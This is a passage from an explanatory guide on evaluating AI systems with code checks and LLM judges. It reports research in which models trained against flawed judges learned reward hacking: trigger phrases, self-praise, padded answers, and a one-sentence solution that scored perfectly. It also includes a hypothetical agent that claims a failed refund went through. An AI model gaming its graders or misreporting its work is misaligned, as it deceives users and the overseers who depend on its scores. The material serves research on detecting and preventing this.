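Once the shop updates its parser to read "45-day", every reply with that wording gets the right verdict. With a judge, the shop can reduce random variation by taking the majority verdict of several runs, but this won't correct a consistent bias toward a certain style, because all the runs will share it.

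### Error that nobody exploits

A judge's sensitivity to wording adds error even if nobody exploits it. If the chatbot phrases its replies in many ways in response to customers' questions, some correct replies will fail and some incorrect ones will pass. Dev and colleagues point out that models tend to format their answers differently, so a judge that is sensitive to layout may score one model higher than another even if neither was designed to exploit this.

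Gaming a judge requires choosing words for their effect on the grade. A programmer could add a comment that calls the code "refined and fully tested", or a training process could reward whichever phrases a judge tends to pass. A judge's consistent preference is the easiest to exploit because the same phrase keeps working. Random variation can be exploited too, if the person can resubmit the same answer until it passes. Resubmitting doesn't help against an assertion, but anyone who has read the assertion's code knows exactly which string to include.

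## Training and selecting systems against a judge

A system can come to exploit a judge's mistakes without anyone intending it. Developers often use a judge's verdicts to train a model or to choose between versions of a prompt, and both procedures favor whatever scores well. If a certain wording sometimes leads the judge to accept a wrong answer, each round of training or selection can make that wording more common.

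### How an occasional error becomes a habit

Suppose the shop trains its chatbot with an LLM judge as the verifier. The judge passes 10% of wrong replies, mostly ones that end with "I have checked this against our current policy." For each customer question, the chatbot writes eight replies, and training compares their rewards, as in the mathematics experiments. On one hard question all eight replies are wrong, but one ends with that sentence and passes. That reply gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4, so training makes the chatbot more likely to write the sentence.

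Later, two or three of the eight replies may end with the sentence, and eventually most do. The judge's false acceptance rate rises even though neither the judge nor its criterion has changed. The planted trigger words in rule-based checkers spread the same way.

If the false acceptance rate reaches 40% while the false rejection rate stays at 5%, the earlier formula gives:

reported pass rate = 40% + (1 − 40% − 5%) × 60% = 73%

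| | False acceptance rate | True pass rate | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 60% | 61% |
| After training, replies no better | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| After training, replies much worse | 40% | 38% | 61% |

The shop would see a 12-point gain where there was none. In the last row, it would see no change even though it had lost more than a third of its correct replies.

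A labelled sample from before training can't correct this. Adjusting the 73% with the old error rates gives 74%, which is further from the truth. An anchor set of old replies doesn't help either, because the judge still scores those as it always did. People have to grade a fresh sample of the trained chatbot's replies.

### The same training with a weak and a strong judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on open-ended medical and science questions. Each question has its own rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. They trained Qwen2.5-7B four times with the same settings, twice on each subject, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

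A panel of three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers with the same rubrics but never supplied a reward. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in each field.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

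| Training judge | Subject | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These are shares of new credits only. They could rise even if the model never learned to exploit the judge, because once real improvement runs out, more of the new credits come from chance. But in that case the training reward should have levelled off too, and with the weak judge it kept rising almost to the end. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 25% to 38% by step 250, then fell to 36% by step 450.

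The pattern was similar on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that score.

The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size:

- The answer met only part of a criterion. For example, it explained fewer items than the criterion required.
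- The judge gave credit for something that the answer never stated, such as the reason for a recommendation.
- The answer covered the right topic or a related idea, but not the specific point the criterion required.

The judge made the first group of errors despite an instruction in its prompt to fail a criterion if any part was missing. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The model seems to have produced more of the answers that the judge already tended to misread. Training larger models (14 and 32 billion parameters) against the weak judge led to a similar rise in the share of wrong credits.

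The two judges were much closer on a separate set of answers that medical experts had graded. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B 80.2 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. Judges that differ modestly in accuracy on ordinary answers can therefore produce very different results when used for training. The fine-tuned mathematical verifier is a more extreme case, since it became more accurate and then failed when used for training.

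Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, but chance can decide how such training ends. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, although the runs differed only in their random seed. They also report that one trained model's answers fooled the stronger judge meant to check them, so agreement among strong judges does not prove quality. Attackers can also craft text to mislead a judge, and larger judges are not reliably safer.

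### Two ways to limit the damage

One way is to stop training in time. Grading every check with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal in the trained model itself. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how likely the same model was to write those answers without the rubric:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

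A gap near zero means that the model already answers much as it would if given the rubric. In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing at around the point where the panel's score peaked, but the training reward did not indicate that training should stop.

Another way is to keep changing what the judge rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no criterion earned a reward every time. Within a step, all answers to the same question were judged on the same criteria so that their rewards were comparable.

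Without this change, their runs repeated the pattern. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a harder set of HealthBench questions. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per token, so developers seldom use such a judge to grade every training answer.

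Leaving out criteria reduced the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell 21.5 points from its peak in the ordinary run and 16.4 points when half the criteria were left out at each step. Averaged over the last 200 steps, leaving out criteria raised the score by 7.0 points in science and 2.0 in medicine. The peak scores were about the same, so a team that stopped at the peak would gain little from this method. The team would still need a better judge, or some other signal, to find the peak.

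### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

If a criterion requires a reply to mention the receipt and the judge passes one that doesn't, the judge has made an error that a better judge would correct. If no criterion mentions the receipt, even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly can reward a bad reply, because the error is in the rubric.

To look for rubric errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original medical model with answers from the version trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The same three models made both comparisons, so the rubric probably accounts for much of the reversal. The table shows the panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

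| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly reward an answer for including things. Criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms" or "advises the user to see a doctor" carried 90.2% of the weight, while only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding problems such as false statements or invented details. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and included more false claims. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria that the answers met rose from 26% to 60%.

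The instructions for the comparison without a rubric may have exaggerated the reversal. The judges were told to pay special attention to false claims, and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors. The original model's answers differed from the trained model's in almost exactly this way. No people compared the answers, so it is unknown how strongly a patient or doctor would prefer the original model's. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics, so the link between the rubrics' emphasis and the longer answers is only a correlation.

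Other measures of progress can miss a rubric error. HealthBench scores rose under the strong judge, but HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three-quarters of their weight rewards answers for what they include. The gap between answers written with and without the rubric also kept narrowing, because it measures only how well the model has learned the rubric.

Judge errors and rubric errors can add up. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The strong judge therefore more than halved the decline in both subjects, and the remaining decline is at least partly due to the rubrics.

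Developers can repair a rubric before training, as in *RubricArmor* (2026). The shop might add the criterion "makes no false statement about refunds". But to apply such a broad criterion, the judge must find errors that nobody has listed, which gives it more chances to make mistakes.

### Planting a bias to see when a model finds it

An ordinary judge has many preferences, not all of them known, so it is hard to tell which one a model has learned to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by planting a known preference. One judge scored each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward if the answer contained one particular irrelevant feature. The trained model had no access to either judge's instructions.

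They tried four features on two kinds of task, medical questions from HealthBench and instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the bonus had clearly raised the reward and the feature was common in high-scoring answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | warm or polite closing | 68 | 1.02 |
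| HealthBench | certain words, such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | certain words, such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | fixed three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | praise for its own answer | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | praise for its own answer | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | warm or polite closing | not observed | |
| HealthBench | fixed three-part layout | not observed | |

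The model exploited six of the eight preferences, after delays of 68 to 478 steps. The odds ratio, calculated from the first 60 steps, helps explain this range. It is the odds that a successful answer contained the feature, divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful answer, so a ratio below 1 means the feature was less common in successful answers. The model generally took longer to exploit features with lower ratios, presumably because training for good answers discouraged them. Six runs are too few to establish the exact relationship.

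Wang and colleagues suggest that the model missed the other two preferences because it rarely produced those features on those tasks. Longer training might have uncovered them. A judge's weakness can therefore go unnoticed in a short trial run and appear in a longer one.

Exploitation lowered scores on the tasks the models had trained for. An untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted preference raised this to 47.4. With a planted preference for certain words, the score was 44.4, and with one for self-praise, it was 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where an LLM judge compares answers, the model that had learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a planted preference, possibly because the benchmark's own judge rewarded the style.

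The bonus was half the maximum rubric score and did not depend on the answer's quality, so these runs probably exaggerate how fast a model would learn to exploit an ordinary judge. All the runs also used the same small model, Qwen3-4B.

### Finding the habit in the training record

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that audits a training run from the information an ordinary team would have: the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores at each step. It has no access to the planted bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones and looks for a feature that has become more common. It then counts that feature at steps in between to find when the rise began.

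The agent flagged all six runs in which the model had exploited the judge. In the VerInstruct run that rewarded certain words, it reported that "empower" began spreading through the answers at about step 132, while the reference put the start at step 116. An audit cost about five cents. General-purpose coding agents given the same files also flagged all six runs, but were less accurate about when the exploitation began.

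A simpler monitor that looked at the answers from each sampled step separately missed three of the six, and showing it the scores did not help. A single reply that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal. The habit is noticeable only when nearly every late reply ends that way and few early ones do.

The published results cover only the runs with exploitation, so they do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Answers also change for good reasons during training. If the shop's replies start to mention the receipt, an auditor that looks only for growing habits might flag the improvement. Testing the agent on the two runs without exploitation would have been a useful start.

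### Rewording answers after training

A team can also check whether a gain in reward came from better content by rewording the trained system's answers and grading them again. Any part of the gain that depended on phrases the judge favours should disappear.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) applied this to process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. Like LLM judges, these are learned graders that read text, but they aren't given a written criterion. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, using only the scores of a process reward model called Skywork as the reward. They then reworded the solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics.

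| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

share of the gain lost = (0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

The other 57% of the gain did not come from better mathematics. Accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%, while the reward climbed above 0.8. The solutions had become elaborate and wrong, and rewording them leaves the argument intact. The rewording test therefore gives a rough minimum for how much of a gain is false.

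A rewording can also lower a score for ordinary reasons, such as clumsy phrasing. To allow for this, a team should reword the untrained system's answers as well:

loss due to training = (trained − trained, reworded) − (untrained − untrained, reworded)

Tiwari and colleagues had some evidence that ordinary rewording has little effect, since it changed the average score by only 0.02 on solutions that did not come from training against the grader. But they used a larger version of Skywork, so this is not an exact control for the 43%. Rewording may also affect scores quite differently on the unusual solutions that training produces.

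The rewording test would not have exposed the flaw in a second grader, based on Qwen. That grader looks for the first wrong step and does not require any content, and the trained model learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so it earned a perfect reward, and presumably would in any other wording. The medical rubrics had the opposite fault. They rewarded content and mostly ignored errors, and the answers became long. Reading a few answers would reveal either problem.

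### Choosing between versions with code or with a judge

A team can also optimize against a judge without training a model, by trying many prompts and keeping the highest-scoring one. Suppose the shop compares two new prompts, using a judge that accepts 95% of correct replies. With the first prompt, 70% of replies are correct and the judge accepts 10% of the wrong ones, so the reported rate is 69.5%. With the second, only 60% are correct, but the replies sound so confident that the judge accepts 40% of the wrong ones, and the reported rate is 73%. The shop would keep the worse prompt and start the next round from it.

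In *Local-First RSI*, Wang and Kong (2026) compared a fixed check and a judge in this role. In their loop, which runs entirely on a laptop, one small model proposes changes to a prompt, and a smaller one follows the prompt to shorten texts without losing required facts and rules. A gate then decides whether to keep the new prompt. The fixed gate scores the shortened texts from 0 to 2 by how many of the required items they contain, and applies a significance test. The other gate is a 32-billion-parameter judge that rates the texts from 0 to 10.

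Wang and Kong gave both gates one prompt that actually improved the results, along with decoys they wrote to please a judge. Some decoys produced flattering phrases or repeated words from the judge's rubric. The table shows the first of three runs.

| Candidate prompt | Change in required items kept (0–2 scale) | Change in judge's rating (0–10 scale) | Fixed gate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | +1.07 | −0.07 | keep | do not keep |
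| Flattering phrases | +0.13 | +3.00 | do not keep | keep |
| Rubric's vocabulary | −0.20 | +2.27 | do not keep | keep |
| Attractive formatting | 0.00 | +2.73 | do not keep | keep |

Over all three runs, the fixed gate kept the real improvement every time and none of the 11 decoys. The judge kept 8 of the decoys and never kept the real improvement. The runs with the fixed gate cost 61% to 75% as much as those with the judge, because counting required items uses no model calls.

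The experiment is tiny, and its design favours the fixed gate. It used 11 decoys in only five styles and one real improvement, which the fixed gate had already accepted in an earlier experiment. Wang and Kong also defined "improvement" by the same count of required items that the fixed gate uses, whereas the judge's rubric covered qualities such as completeness and professionalism. Part of the difference therefore comes from the two gates measuring different things. The judge was also a weak model, compressed to run on a laptop, so the result is weak evidence of how a leading model would do if its prompt listed the required items.

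The result shows why it is hard to raise a score on a fixed check through style, since a flattering phrase can't change a count of required facts. But a fixed gate can only be used where code can score the quality that matters, and Wang and Kong exclude open-ended writing for this reason.

Their fixed gate also needed repairs before it worked. Early versions accepted nothing for 30 rounds in a row, although some of the proposed prompts were better. One version's scores were too coarse to show an improvement. Another pooled the results from easy and hard texts, so the differences between texts hid the differences between prompts. After Wang and Kong switched to finer scores and compared the two prompts on each text separately, the gate accepted an improvement in the next round.

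## Combining fixed assertions and judges in one evaluation

Wang and Kong's fixed gate counted required facts, and their judge rated qualities such as professionalism. Many products need both kinds of measurement. For example, a support agent has to be polite, and the refund it promises has to go through.

### One refund, four kinds of check

Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations includes an example in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. The example divides the requirements among four graders.

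| Requirement | Grader | What it would miss alone |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket is resolved and the refund processed | State check (code that reads the final database) | A refund of the wrong amount, or to somebody whose identity the agent never verified |
| The agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and sent a confirmation | Tool-call check (code that reads the log of the agent's actions) | A refund call that returned an error |
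| The conversation took at most 10 turns | Transcript check (code) | Everything except length |
| The agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up | LLM judge | A refund that the agent promised but never made |

Suppose the agent tries to issue the refund, the payment system returns an error, and the agent writes a warm, clear message saying the money is on its way. The judge passes the message. The tool-call check also passes if it looks only at which tools the agent called and with what amounts. Only the state check fails. If the agent instead refunds a stranger without asking who they are, the state check passes and the tool-call check fails.

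The example does not require the agent to verify the customer's identity before it pays. Anthropic generally advises against requiring tool calls in a fixed order, because agents often find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. But an identity check is useless after the payment, so a team would have to add a rule about the order here.

If the company raises its refund limit, somebody has to edit the 100 in the tool-call check, but the judge's criterion can stay the same because it refers to whatever policy the agent looked up.

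Anthropic says that teams usually use judges to assess both communication and goal completion in conversations, because many questions have several good answers. For a refund, leaving goal completion to a judge would mean giving up the only check that confirms the payment.

### A failed check and a better flight

Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after finding a loophole in the policy. Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the user than the one the benchmark expected.

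Whether this was a false rejection depends on what the airline wants. If the airline accepts anything the policy allows agents to do, the check was too narrow. If it would close the loophole as soon as it found out, the agent helped the customer but did not meet the specification. A judge could not have settled this either, because it might pass the agent if its prompt contained only the policy and the conversation, and fail it if the prompt also contained the expected outcome. Running both graders would still be useful, because a person could review the cases where they disagree.

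### Why matching rankings can hide different verdicts

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses both code and an LLM judge to evaluate agents on 600 computer tasks in which they receive conflicting information. In one scenario, another agent reports from old data that a software release is working, while a live dashboard shows that it is failing. The agent under test has to work out which is right and undo the release.

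Of the 3,284 required checks, 34.9% are in code and 65.1% go to an LLM judge. Software generated the code checks by carrying out a reference solution for each task and recording what changed. The judge's criteria concern specific files, and it votes three times on each criterion. All three votes agreed in 97.5% of cases, but nobody compared the verdicts with human ones, so this figure measures consistency, not accuracy.

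The code checks and the judge's checks ranked the 15 tested models in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. They could still have disagreed on individual outputs, as the invented example below shows.

| Model | Passed by code | Passed by judge | Outputs on which they disagree, if the verdicts are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 48% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 48% |

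The graders rank the models identically but give opposite verdicts on almost half of the outputs from B and C. A ranking uses only each model's total, so graders can produce the same ranking while passing different outputs.

CLASHarness showed a similar pattern. Stronger models tended to do better on both kinds of check, but on individual checks, the correlation between finding the right visual evidence and resolving the conflict was only 0.02. The code and the judge checked different requirements, so neither could replace the other.

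### Rubrics written from the project's code

A judge and code can also be alternatives for the same job. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compares them at picking the best of 16 patches for each problem in SWE-bench Verified.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project's files, without access to the hidden tests or the real fix, and wrote a rubric of about 20 items. These covered where the patch should make changes, what the issue requires, how the code should behave, and bad practices such as weakening existing tests. Each item had a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then read each patch without running it and scored it by the weighted share of items the patch met.

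For comparison, Sonnet 4.5 also explored each project and wrote tests that were run automatically on the same patches. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5's tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5's opinion, with no rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
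| Sonnet 4.5's rubric, graded by GPT-5 | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| The hidden tests (best possible) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics beat tests written by a model, but this is little evidence of how they compare with tests written by a project's own developers. The developers' tests determined which patches counted as correct, and some of those tests reject correct patches.

Sonnet 4.5 wrote more specific rubrics when it could read the project's files. Without access, it wrote an item about modifying the file "that contains HTML generation logic", while with access it named the class `KeyboardTransform` in `transforms.py`. Selecting patches with the rubrics written without access gave worse patches and lowered the two results by 4.0 and 1.4 points.

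But a specific item can be too narrow, like the pylint test that required one function name. The projects' own fixes, which pass all the hidden tests, averaged only 0.82 out of 1 on Sonnet 4.5's rubrics. One recurring reason was that the rubrics were too strict about where to make the change.

The judge's consistency also depended on which model wrote the rubric. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 100 items written by Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by Qwen3-32B, five times each. Its verdict varied on 2% of Sonnet 4.5's items and 9% of Qwen3-32B's. The samples are small, but the judge was the same, so much of the difference is probably because Sonnet 4.5's items were clearer.

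Some patches passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure, and the patch avoided the crash by returning an empty box. GPT-5 reviewed such cases and classed 54% of the failed rubric items as useful, often because the patch missed the underlying cause or an unusual input. It classed the other 46% as redundant, too strict or otherwise unhelpful. GPT-5 was reviewing its own verdicts, so people might have classed some items differently. Adding the rubric score to the score from Sonnet 4.5's tests can select better patches than using either score alone.

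### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

METR compared the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgment of four maintainers of projects in the benchmark. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes.

To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' test scores were still 24 points higher on average than their scores from maintainers, down from 35 points.

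The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem. Better tests could catch many of the functional faults, but assessing readability requires a different grader. An earlier METR comparison used its own reviewers on 18 tasks whose changes averaged over 500 lines instead of 17, so its results are not directly comparable.

METR also checked whether the tests rejected valid patches. For 27 issues, maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. With so small a sample, the true share of such issues could be as high as 19%, so this result does not contradict the higher estimates of unfair tests. The study gave the agents no chance to respond to feedback, and the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

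The coding company Cognition has tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain how it combines several kinds of grader:

- Code runs tests and style checks, and limits which files a patch may change and by how much.
- Code also runs the agent's own new tests on the unfixed project, where they must fail. A test that passes there doesn't detect the problem.
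- A model can adapt the benchmark's tests to a patch that uses different names, and code then runs them. This could rescue a correct patch for pylint-4551, though the model might also remove a real requirement.
- An LLM judge assesses qualities such as readability.

One task requires a function, `LOG_WARNING`, to print every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest straight to the error output. The screen shows the same text either way, so a test of the program's output can't detect the difference. But if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` prints, the first line of each of these warnings will be separated from the rest, so the benchmark fails the patch.

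Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 43% more criteria that a patch must meet. Some test thoroughness, such as whether an agent told about a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in related code. Like the wide tests in SWE-bench, these criteria enforce requirements that the task does not state. Cognition argues that a good developer would infer these requirements from the instructions and the code, but reasonable developers may disagree about what is obvious.

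To find unfair criteria, each task's author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes. The author also submits a deliberately bad solution to see whether it passes. In 80% of tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviews kept finding cases that the merged code had overlooked. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version of the benchmark. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check how much of the drop comes from overly strict criteria.

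### Rules for combining verdicts

When two graders check the same requirement, a team can require a pass from both or accept a pass from either. The table uses the hypothetical assertion and judge introduced at the start and treats their errors as independent.

| Rule | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion alone | 1% | 14% |
| Judge alone | 10% | 5% |
| Both must pass | 0.1% | 18.3% |
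| Either may pass | 10.9% | 0.7% |

Requiring an output to pass both the fixed assertions and the judge lets through fewer bad outputs than using either grader alone, but rejects more good ones. Accepting an output that passes either one does the reverse. Both graders often get the same difficult outputs wrong, so these effects would be smaller than if their errors were independent.

The team doesn't need to run the judge on every answer. If a pass from either grader is enough, it can send the judge only the answers that fail the assertion, as the mathematical hybrids do. If an answer must pass both, it can send only those that pass the assertion. The second arrangement is safer in training because gibberish will normally fail the assertion and never reach the judge.

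The choice is different when each grader checks a separate requirement, as in the refund example. Suppose there are ten criteria, and the judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria an output meets and wrongly passes 10% of the criteria it doesn't meet.

| Rule | Perfect outputs that fail | Outputs with one broken requirement that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must pass | 40% | 6% |
| At least nine must pass | 9% | 66% |

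If an output must pass all ten checks, one mistake by the judge fails a perfect output, and the judge has ten chances to make one. Allowing one failure prevents most of these false failures, but it also passes most outputs that break a requirement. A weighted score with a pass mark has the same weakness, because an agent that never verified the customer's identity could make up the lost points by being polite.

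Requiring a system to pass every check in a task can also make it look weaker than its average check score does. In CLASHarness, GPT-6 Astra passed 66.8% of the checks in an average task but only 28.7% of the tasks. Its failures tended to fall in the same tasks, which left more tasks without any. If they had been spread at random, it would have passed about 14% of the tasks.

FrontierCode combines the two rules. A patch that fails any essential criterion, called a blocker, scores zero. Other patches receive a weighted score, so poor style lowers a working fix's score without reducing it to zero. For the refund, a team might use identity, amount and payment as blockers and give weights to empathy and clarity. Errors in blockers do the most harm. If each blocker wrongly failed 1% of good patches, independently of the others, about 10% of good patches would score zero with ten blockers and about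 13% with 14.

Anthropic recommends partial credit, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to make the payment is better than one that fails immediately. A team can give that credit in a separate score and still count the task as failed.

### What the graders cost

Suppose the shop grades 1,000 replies on ten criteria, with three votes on each. That takes 30,000 judge calls. If each call uses 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for the policy, the reply, the criterion and the verdict, the total is 60 million tokens. The prices below are averages calculated from what Lai and colleagues report for running each model as an agent.

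| Judge | Price per million tokens | Three votes every time | Third vote only if the first two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.19 | $11 | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.78 | $47 | $31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.07 | $124 | $84 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.15 | $309 | $208 |

The method in the last column costs a third less because it skips the third vote when the first two agree. The verdicts stay the same, since a third vote can't change the majority at that point. If all three votes agree 97.5% of the time, as in CLASHarness, the first two will differ in about 1.7% of cases. The actual cost would depend on how much reasoning the judge writes, because generated text costs more than input text.

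The same 10,000 checks would cost almost nothing in code if they were string searches or simple database queries. Running software tests costs more because each patch needs its own isolated environment. Raghavendra and colleagues put the cost of running tests at $0.001 per patch, compared with $0.003 for grading a patch by rubric. But Sonnet 4.5's tests cost $0.499 per problem to write, while its rubrics cost $0.245. The tests would become the cheaper option only after about 127 patches for the same problem.

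People's time can cost much more. FrontierCode's developers spent over 40 hours on each task. OpenAI needed 5,097 expert reviews to select the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and many faults remained.

The next table shows the shop's estimated labour costs for a year, using invented figures. Staff cost $60 an hour. A code check takes two hours to write or revise, and a judge's criterion takes half an hour. For each audit, a person grades 200 replies on the criterion, at 30 seconds each.

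| Work over a year | Code checks | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Write ten criteria | $1,200 | $300 |
| Audit all ten | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Revise ten criteria as requirements change | $1,200 | $300 |
| Audit the revised criteria | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Test two updates of the judge model, four hours each | none | $480 |
| Total | $4,400 | $3,080 |

The judge saves $1,320 in labour, but each run costs money. With three votes every time, the saving would cover about 115 runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, 10 with Claude Sonnet 5 and 4 with Claude Opus 5. A team that grades every version of its product would therefore want to use code wherever code can express the requirement. A smaller test set also lowers the cost. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, and grading 50 replies would cost about $15 even with Opus 5.

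Auditing is the easiest part of this work to skip, but an unnoticed fault can make the whole evaluation misleading. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then found vague tasks, tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly, and a check that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs and a switch to less restrictive agent software, the model scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed.
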